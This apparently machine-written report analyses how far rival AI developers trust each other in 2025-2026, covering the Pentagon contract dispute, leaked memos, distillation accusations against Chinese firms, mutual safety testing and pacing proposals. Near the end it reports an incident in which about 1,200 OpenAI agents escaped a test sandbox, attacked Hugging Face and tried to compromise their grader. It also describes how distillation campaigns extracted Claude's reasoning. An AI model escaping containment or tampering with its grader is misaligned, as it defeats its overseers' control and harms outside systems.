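These posts add very little to the court record, in which both men made the same accusations under oath. The two still agreed in public in September 2026, when both quickly supported Dario Amodei's call for pacing. *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) describes this as an unusual show of agreement among three fierce rivals.

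The best-known image of the hostility came from a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, eleven days after the Super Bowl. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, took the hands of the people beside him and beckoned 13 technology leaders to raise their hands in a chain. Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, avoided touching for several seconds and then each raised a fist, according to *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026). Altman later said he had been "confused" and "wasn't sure what we were supposed to be doing". Anthropic declined to comment.

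Altman and Amodei probably did not want to hold hands. Altman's explanation may account for the first moment, but everyone else on the stage had worked out what to do. But the photograph is evidence of dislike rather than distrust, and within about a week Altman asked the US government not to punish Amodei's company.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

The next dispute concerned safety directly, and it did more damage. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, already used Claude on its classified networks. It wanted Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of the model. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two limits, which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained as follows:

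- **No mass domestic surveillance.** The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought that the law had not caught up.
- **No fully autonomous weapons**, which select and attack targets without a person. Amodei accepted that the country might need them one day but said that current models were not reliable enough.

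Officials denied that they wanted to use AI in either way. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was asking only to use AI for "all lawful purposes" and set a deadline of 5:01 pm on 27 February, according to Zeale's *OpenAI swoops in to sign contract with War Dept*. When Anthropic let the deadline pass, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company before.

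Hegseth said that all military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

OpenAI sided with Anthropic on some points but also negotiated its own deal with the department. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman opened talks a day after Hegseth met Amodei. He argued against the label and said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. Hours after Anthropic missed the deadline, he announced the deal.

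The companies explain the deal very differently. OpenAI gave its account in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei gave his in a memo to staff that soon leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* and NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* both quote the memo.

| Issue | Anthropic's account | OpenAI's account |
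|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Analysing data that the government has bought can be lawful, so a contract has to rule it out | The department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and the contract makes this explicit |
| Autonomous weapons | The secretary of war can change the policy on human control by himself | The contract refers to current law and policy, and the models run only in the cloud, not on weapons |
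| Technical safeguards | "Maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" | OpenAI controls the safeguards, and its own cleared staff stay involved |
| Why only OpenAI signed | OpenAI wanted to placate its employees, while Anthropic wanted to prevent abuses | OpenAI doesn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal |

Reason (2026) observed that the department had just punished Anthropic over the same limits that Altman announced. The contract language OpenAI published is looser than his announcement. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The ban would appear to lapse if the department dropped that requirement, although OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's rules.

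The first version did not mention bought data either. On 2 March, after employees and the public objected, OpenAI added a clause against tracking Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

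Amodei said his own talks with the department had failed over bought data. He told staff that near the end, the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Days later the department gave OpenAI a clause on the same subject. Officials may have wanted to punish Anthropic and no longer cared about the wording, or they may have conceded less to OpenAI than it seems, since the clause covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Lawyers told the Financial Times that this could leave room for surveillance the government called incidental.

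OpenAI's decision to sign is better evidence about coordination than anything either man said. Both companies claimed the same limits, and the department resisted putting them in writing. OpenAI opposed the label but signed before the department had withdrawn it, giving up its strongest means of helping Anthropic. Several agencies, including the State Department, then began replacing Claude with OpenAI's models.

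OpenAI had never promised to refuse the work, so it broke no agreement, and an explicit pact to refuse it together might have been illegal. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. If its leaders sincerely believed that their safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's, they had no safety reason to refuse. Still, a developer that turns down profitable work on safety grounds should expect OpenAI to consider taking it. The same worry would arise in a slowdown, because if a company delayed a model, its customers could buy from a competitor.

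### Amodei's memo and his apology

Amodei wrote the memo of about 1,600 words to more than 2,000 employees within hours of OpenAI's announcement. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch". He also wrote that Altman was undercutting public support for Anthropic to make it easier for the administration to punish it.

Outsiders can assess some of the arguments in the memo. Amodei pointed out that a model can't tell whether a person is supervising a weapon, or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. A user can often get around a model's refusals by lying about the data. These are good reasons to doubt safeguards that rely on a model's own judgement. They are weaker reasons to doubt OpenAI's other precautions, such as keeping its models off the devices that would run a weapon.

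His accusation about Altman's motive does not fit the public record well. Altman had told the department that the label was a mistake, and OpenAI repeated this in writing the day after the deal. On the day the memo leaked, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy work, said the company was trying to have the label removed. Altman could have wanted both the contract and a fair outcome for Anthropic.

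The Information published the memo on 4 March. The next day Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, took this as a veiled reply to Amodei's claim that Altman had given Trump "dictator-style praise". Amodei apologised the same day for the memo's tone. He said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date, but he did not withdraw any particular accusation. He was trying to reopen talks with the department, and his investors wanted the quarrel to end, so he may have meant the apology for officials at least as much as for Altman.

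Executives sometimes write internal memos for outsiders. Altman declared a "code red" over Google's progress in late 2025, and Renbarger, Newcomer and Weber (2025) argued in *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Shows the Power of Perceptions in the AI Race* that he must have known a message to thousands of employees would reach the press. Amodei also had outsiders in mind when he wrote his memo, since he wrote that his main concern was to stop Altman's version from persuading OpenAI's staff. But calling those employees gullible was unlikely to win them over, and insulting Trump made a settlement with his administration harder. Amodei denied that Anthropic had leaked the memo, and the company had no obvious reason to leak it.

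A damaging memo is therefore better evidence of distrust than an advertisement. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that one chief executive distrusts another. If the executive would approve a mocking advertisement with probability 0.8 when he distrusts the rival and 0.6 when he doesn't, seeing one raises the chance of distrust only to 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. If the corresponding probabilities for writing a memo like Amodei's are 0.2 and 0.05, seeing the memo raises the chance to 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. These figures are illustrative, and the apology should lower the second result somewhat. But Amodei very probably distrusted Altman in early March 2026, at least about the Pentagon.

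### Employees who supported a rival

Many employees did not share their leaders' hostility. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to refuse the same two military uses. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic hours after it sued. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Its headline is misleading because the signatories represented themselves, not their employers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal.

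Kalinowski's resignation is the strongest evidence because she gave up a senior job, a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues. The signatories of the brief also had a selfish reason to help, since a government that could blacklist Anthropic over a contract could do the same to their employers. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members include OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia, probably wrote to the department about the label for the same reason.

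The employees had some influence. OpenAI tightened its contract within three days, after complaints from its staff and others. Their influence matters for a slowdown because they would have to carry it out. If hundreds of them care more about a safety limit than about which company proposed it, an agreement between developers could survive a good deal of hostility between chief executives.

### Rival political spending

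The companies and their leaders have also funded opposing political groups. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, four days after the Super Bowl, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

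Leading the Future had many donors and Brockman gave his own money, while Anthropic gave as a company, so these sums do not compare the two companies' spending. Brockman and his wife also reportedly donated $25 million to a committee supporting Trump. Amodei claimed in his memo that such donations were among the real reasons the administration preferred OpenAI. He was in a position to hear officials' complaints, but he was also explaining a lost contract to his staff.

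Political donations cost much more than insults, so they are better evidence of what the donors want. They are not evidence of dishonesty, because a developer's position on a law doesn't determine whether it will obey that law. The spending shows a real disagreement about regulation. Regulation could allow companies that don't trust each other to slow down together, because a regulator could punish cheating. Brockman's side made coordination more dependent on trust by opposing strict rules. An opponent of Anthropic would answer that strict rules also protect established developers from smaller ones. Amodei rejected this in August 2026 and said he wanted rules that slowed the largest companies and gave smaller ones an advantage.

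The two companies' positions have since moved closer. By October 2026, OpenAI had endorsed stricter state safety laws and a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives under which independent experts would assess leading developers' systems, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на OpenAI*. The newspaper, summarising Altman's interview with Politico, links the change to hacking incidents involving OpenAI's own models. Those incidents seem to have done more to change OpenAI's policy than any improvement in its relations with Anthropic.

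Altman still described a large difference with Amodei. He thought the world should accept some bad outcomes, such as fraud and large hacking attacks, in exchange for making AI widely available, and he opposed leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Anthropic replied that its proposals covered only the most advanced models. But Altman would not accept the gravest outcomes, including humanity losing control of AI. The main purpose of a slowdown would be to prevent those outcomes, so the two men could disagree about hacking and fraud and still have the same reason to slow down.

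### The hurried release of ChatGPT

None of this shows whether rivalry changes what the companies do with their models. The best evidence that it does is OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. According to Reuters, OpenAI had been developing a "super-assistant", and its co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. After Altman heard the rumours, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 instead.

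If this is right, OpenAI brought the release forward by more than three months because it feared one competitor. The claim is more specific than most claims about racing because it includes a cause and two dates. But the four sources are anonymous and were describing events more than three years old, and a plan OpenAI considered "at one point" may not have been its plan in November. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. Schulman did not respond, and Reuters reports no answer from OpenAI about the release itself.

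The episode is evidence of racing but not of a broken promise. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. OpenAI had not agreed to wait, and there is no evidence that either company asked about the other's plans. Anthropic then took about three years to catch up. This is close to the worst result for a company in the assurance game, which is to hold back while the other goes ahead. Anthropic's leaders would be less willing to hold back alone a second time.

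It is harder to say whether the hurry made anything less safe. The people who spoke to Reuters described a rush to ship a product, not a decision to skip tests. The larger effect was probably indirect, since ChatGPT's success convinced other companies that they had to compete.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept responding to each other. Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them, and OpenAI put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic's did well. Both released new flagship models in the week before the Super Bowl. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that people now bet that whenever one developer releases something, the other will follow. Most competing companies copy successful products and watch each other's launches, so these responses are much weaker evidence of harm than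 the events of November 2022.

### What the companies tell investors

Plans to sell shares gave OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to criticise each other in 2026. In April, OpenAI told investors that it was adding computing capacity faster than Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports. It also told them that Anthropic's accounting overstated revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after it pays Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80.

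Anthropic answered that it follows established practice because it is the main seller and its partners are distributors. Investors need to know about the difference, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic deceived anyone. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made the same criticism in a memo to employees. Two of Reuters' sources said she wanted to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth.

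Altman's remarks about going public show how hard it is to tell what a chief executive thinks from his public statements. In the first half of 2026, according to Reuters, he clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, because he wanted to list shares sooner than she thought practical. *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 17 November, with Anthropic about to list first, both were playing down the importance of the order. Altman may have changed his mind, since in September he had called a listing that year "ill-advised" because of concerns about safety. But he also had little to gain from telling investors that he minded Anthropic listing first.

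### Altman on Anthropic's safety

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic expected its shares to start trading, an interviewer at a New York Times conference asked Altman about Anthropic's approach to safety. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he said, according to TheWrap. He called for common safety standards and more openness between competitors.

Altman had reasons to say this whether or not he meant it. Doubt about Anthropic's safety could put off investors just before its listing, and US rules on share offerings would have made it risky for Anthropic to answer freely. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental AI systems, which OpenAI disputes. A chief executive facing such a lawsuit benefits if the public sees safety as a problem for the whole industry.

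But Altman did not accuse Anthropic of lying or of pretending to care, as Amodei had accused OpenAI in March. "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," he said. He said that neither company could see what the other was doing. That is very likely true, and it would keep trust low even between companies that liked each other, but it is easier to fix than dislike. OpenAI had announced that Monday that it would bring in outside researchers, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate the safety of its models. If Anthropic could rely on their findings, it would not have to take Altman's word. Until then, both companies would be deciding how fast to go with little knowledge of each other's precautions.

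## Denied access, accusations of copying and other business conduct

AI developers also sell to each other and buy from the same suppliers. A company that refuses a paying customer gives up revenue, so the refusal is usually better evidence of what the company thinks than a remark at a conference. That evidence is weaker when the lost revenue is small, and in some of these disputes it was probably very small.

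### Anthropic restricts Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's coding tool ran on models from several developers. Reports had said that OpenAI would buy the company for $3 billion, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that they were the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for long-term customers.

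Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, replied that his company had wanted to pay for full capacity, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Windsurf found other providers for the older Claude models but couldn't get direct access to Claude 4. Its competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have that access from the first day (The American Bazaar, 2025).

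Anthropic restricted the access of Windsurf, a customer, because of a planned purchase by OpenAI that neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) found the lack of confirmation striking. The purchase later fell through.

This was ordinary commercial self-protection. Anthropic had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, that February and had no reason to help OpenAI compete with it. Anthropic also gave up little by refusing Windsurf if other customers were waiting for the same computing power. Windsurf's programmers were not exchanging safety findings with Anthropic, so the refusal did no obvious harm to safety cooperation.

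### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, which had been using Claude through its API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before GPT-5 launched, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes his statement from WIRED.

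*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI defended its use of the access as industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The company said it respected Anthropic's decision but called it "disappointing considering our API remains available to them", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI’s access to its Claude models*.

The two accounts are compatible, because the same test can serve both safety and competition. According to The Decoder, WIRED reported that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and on requests involving child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation. If OpenAI found that Claude handled requests about self-harm better and then corrected its own model, that model would become both safer and more competitive.

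Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". This exception matters more for coordination than the ban does, because it preserved the access safety researchers need, and the two companies did test each other's models for safety in 2025. But the ban somewhat reduced OpenAI's ability to check Anthropic's models independently, because Anthropic could now decide which tests qualified, and OpenAI had to ask permission, while an ordinary customer can test a model without telling anyone.

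### Scale AI loses customers

Scale AI was preparing training data for several competing developers when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, a process it said had begun before Meta's investment. Scale said it remained committed to protecting its customers' data.

A supplier like Scale sees which questions a developer pays people to answer, and can infer from them where the developer's models are weak and what it plans to improve. Google had reason to keep such information from a company that Meta half owned, even if it didn't think Meta was dishonest. Even if Scale kept every secret, its customers would have had trouble confirming it. Their departure is therefore weak evidence of distrust between particular companies, but it shows how easily competitors can stop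 sharing a supplier. Outside testers such as Virtue AI face the same problem.

### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor and changes its mind

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another maker of coding tools. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any future models before then.

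OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and cites two past breaches as evidence. Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Benzinga, he testified that xAI had used distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) on OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Grok.

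Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he was sorry about the decision and that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic (Business Today, 2026), though he had an obvious reason to play down the loss. The Free Press Journal reported that Cursor and OpenAI were still talking, and that Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had refused to supply a coding tool that OpenAI was about to own, but was willing to supply one owned by xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Anthropic was by then buying computing power from SpaceX, which probably explains the difference better than any view about which rival was more honest.

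OpenAI's stated reason concerns trust much more directly than the insults about advertising. The testimony is also unusually good evidence, because Musk was admitting something that hurt his own side. Suppose the probability of secretly breaking a competitor's terms in this way is 0.3 for a company that generally keeps its promises and 0.6 for one that doesn't. Learning of the breach should then lower trust from 0.7 to 0.21/0.39, or about 0.54. These figures are illustrative, but they put the breach between a public feud and a broken safety pledge, which seems about right. Terms of service are standard conditions that a supplier writes for everyone, and Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking them too.

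However, OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement covering its most capable models, including Astra. SpaceX had just renamed the tool Grok Build. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

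Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind or say what the protections are. TechCrunch guesses, and Clubic repeats, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular feature and perhaps win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. The August notice may also have been partly a precaution, because OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

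If the protections make copying more difficult or easier to detect, OpenAI could sign without trusting Musk any more than it had in August. This would fit the theory that companies can make up for low trust by reducing what they lose if the other side cheats. But when trust is low, this contract is much easier to agree to than a slowdown. It earns OpenAI money from the first day, and OpenAI can presumably stop supplying its models if it discovers a breach. A developer that paused while its rival secretly kept training couldn't get the lost months back.

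### How distillation works and why it is hard to prove

Developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models, usually to make smaller, cheaper versions. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The simplest form of distillation has three steps.

1. The developer collects many prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as writing code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
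3. It trains the student to produce similar answers to the same prompts.

The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and the developer then uses the grades for reinforcement learning. Either way, the developer benefits from expensive research while paying only for the teacher's outputs.

An outsider who examines only the finished student model will struggle to prove any of this. Two models may answer alike because their developers used similar methods or the same public data, and the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. A developer can also obtain a rival's outputs without contacting the rival. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

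The company that owns the teacher model has better evidence because it can see the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look like the collection of training data. The owner's records don't show what the other company did with the answers, so without internal documents or an admission like Musk's, the owner has to infer it.

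### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI said in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used its data to train a rival model without permission. DeepSeek had said it spent about $5.6 million on training, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

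Anthropic's accusations in 2026 were far more detailed. The table gives its main figures. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

| Accused company | When Anthropic made the accusation | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 for the first three companies |
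| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the same 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026, for May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

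Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the companies got around this through resellers that open thousands of accounts under false identities and replace each account Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. It said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched data from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other AI companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems, which makes the attributions more credible.

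The largest campaign was Alibaba's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba then allegedly used the results to train its Qwen models. On the busiest day it made nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 850 per account, far more than a person could type.

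The September report also named Xiaomi, Zhipu and SenseTime. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports a different kind of accusation, that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own, and kept them for training.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and it hadn't answered Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June either. The Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, gave the fullest defence in the Chinese press. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation'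 claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation was standard in the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". His argument doesn't answer the charge about false accounts, but it has more force against Anthropic's wider complaint about copying, since music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic defends that training as fair use.

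Silence isn't an admission, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind Anthropic's counts. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American developers. Together, this evidence makes large-scale distillation very likely, but how much it helped is far less clear. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for limits on chip exports, which it already supported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure the role of distillation in Chinese AI as a whole.

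### A common opponent

Distillation gave the American developers a reason to help each other. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical signs of these campaigns with other AI developers and cloud companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI were exchanging information about attackers in the same year as the Super Bowl commercials and Amodei's memo.

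This kind of cooperation needs little trust. As with the advice that von Hippel's steel engineers traded, the sender gives up almost nothing by sharing a list of suspicious accounts, and the recipient can check the list against its own records. Sharing these lists also creates working contacts between security teams, which they can use to pass on other warnings. Anthropic also told other AI companies that the operators of a network of deceptive dating apps were using those companies' models alongside Claude.

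Anthropic believes that antitrust rules make even this kind of sharing harder for American developers, and in June it asked Congress to make it easier. If companies hesitate to exchange lists of fraudulent accounts, they will probably be much more cautious about exchanging training plans.

Defences against distillation can also hinder safety work. Anthropic has introduced measures to stop customers from extracting Claude's reasoning, and has tightened identity checks for security research programmes because false applicants had exploited them. Both steps are reasonable protection against copying, but outside researchers study a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, which will be harder if the developer hides it from everyone. An exception for known safety researchers, like the one Anthropic offered OpenAI in 2025, would avoid much of this harm.

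A shared opponent may help the American companies cooperate but make a wider slowdown harder. A developer that expects Chinese competitors to copy its work and keep advancing will be reluctant to pause, even if it trusts its American rivals. But copying also makes the followers dependent on the leaders. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it had not released to the general public. If the leading developers withheld their most capable models, companies that relied on distillation would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too.

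## What the rivals did together while they were fighting

Between 2025 and the end of 2026, while the lawsuits and insults continued, some developers tested a rival's model, some let outside inspectors in and some held back a training run. These steps required more sacrifice than exchanging lists of fraudulent accounts, which requires almost none, and they are the most direct evidence on whether developers can cooperate. But two companies that slow down in the same season may have decided to do so independently rather than coordinated.

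In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results in August, the same month Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic's testers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure. The exercise shows that the two companies could work together on safety during a commercial dispute. It required very little trust, though, because each company could read the models' answers for itself. The tests also covered only public models, so neither company learned what the other was training.

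### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories could not commit their employers to anything. Signing by name carried some risk, since managers could read the list, and the number of anonymous signatures suggests that many people took that risk seriously.

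The letter shows that concern about speed was common among employees of competing companies. It also seems to have influenced at least one chief executive, Dario Amodei, who six weeks later used the same phrase as the title of an essay and linked to the employees' site.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was a July incident, described in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for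 sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he didn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. His case for using the extra time is stronger. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have such behaviour to study.

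He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside experts lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
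3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this let others watch Anthropic but did not slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depended on someone else. That accurately described the pledge in September. Amodei also set a limit on any slowdown, arguing that if American companies gave up more time than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

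Three rivals replied within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk replied first, with "Dario is right." Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had supported the proposed six-month pause in 2023. Altman agreed about ninety minutes after Musk and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. In the evening, Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

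Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If so, Meta gave up some time, whereas Musk gave up nothing when he endorsed pacing.

Altman's reply is the most informative of the four because it contained a promise he could later break. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That made it harder for him to blame the law later if OpenAI did nothing. Musk and Hassabis did not name any action they would take themselves, so no one could later check whether they had followed through.

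The speed of the replies is weak evidence of trust. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Companies that expected harsh rules had good reason to support milder ones, whether or not they trusted each other.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Ya Libnan, reprinting an Axios article, describes it as a voluntary accord to "self-police".

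The accord's main advance is including Meta and xAI, which were not founders of the Frontier Model Forum. But its provisions concern oversight rather than the speed of development, and no company had to give up a release or a training run to sign. Rivals can see whether a company has appointed an auditor, but not how much the company shows that auditor.

### Pauses compared with endorsements

Two companies did more than sign or reply. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November to January. The table compares these actions with the other pledges.

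| Pledge or act | Does it bind? | What does it cost? | Can a rival check it? | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements by Musk and Hassabis | No | Nothing | There is nothing to check | They promised no action |
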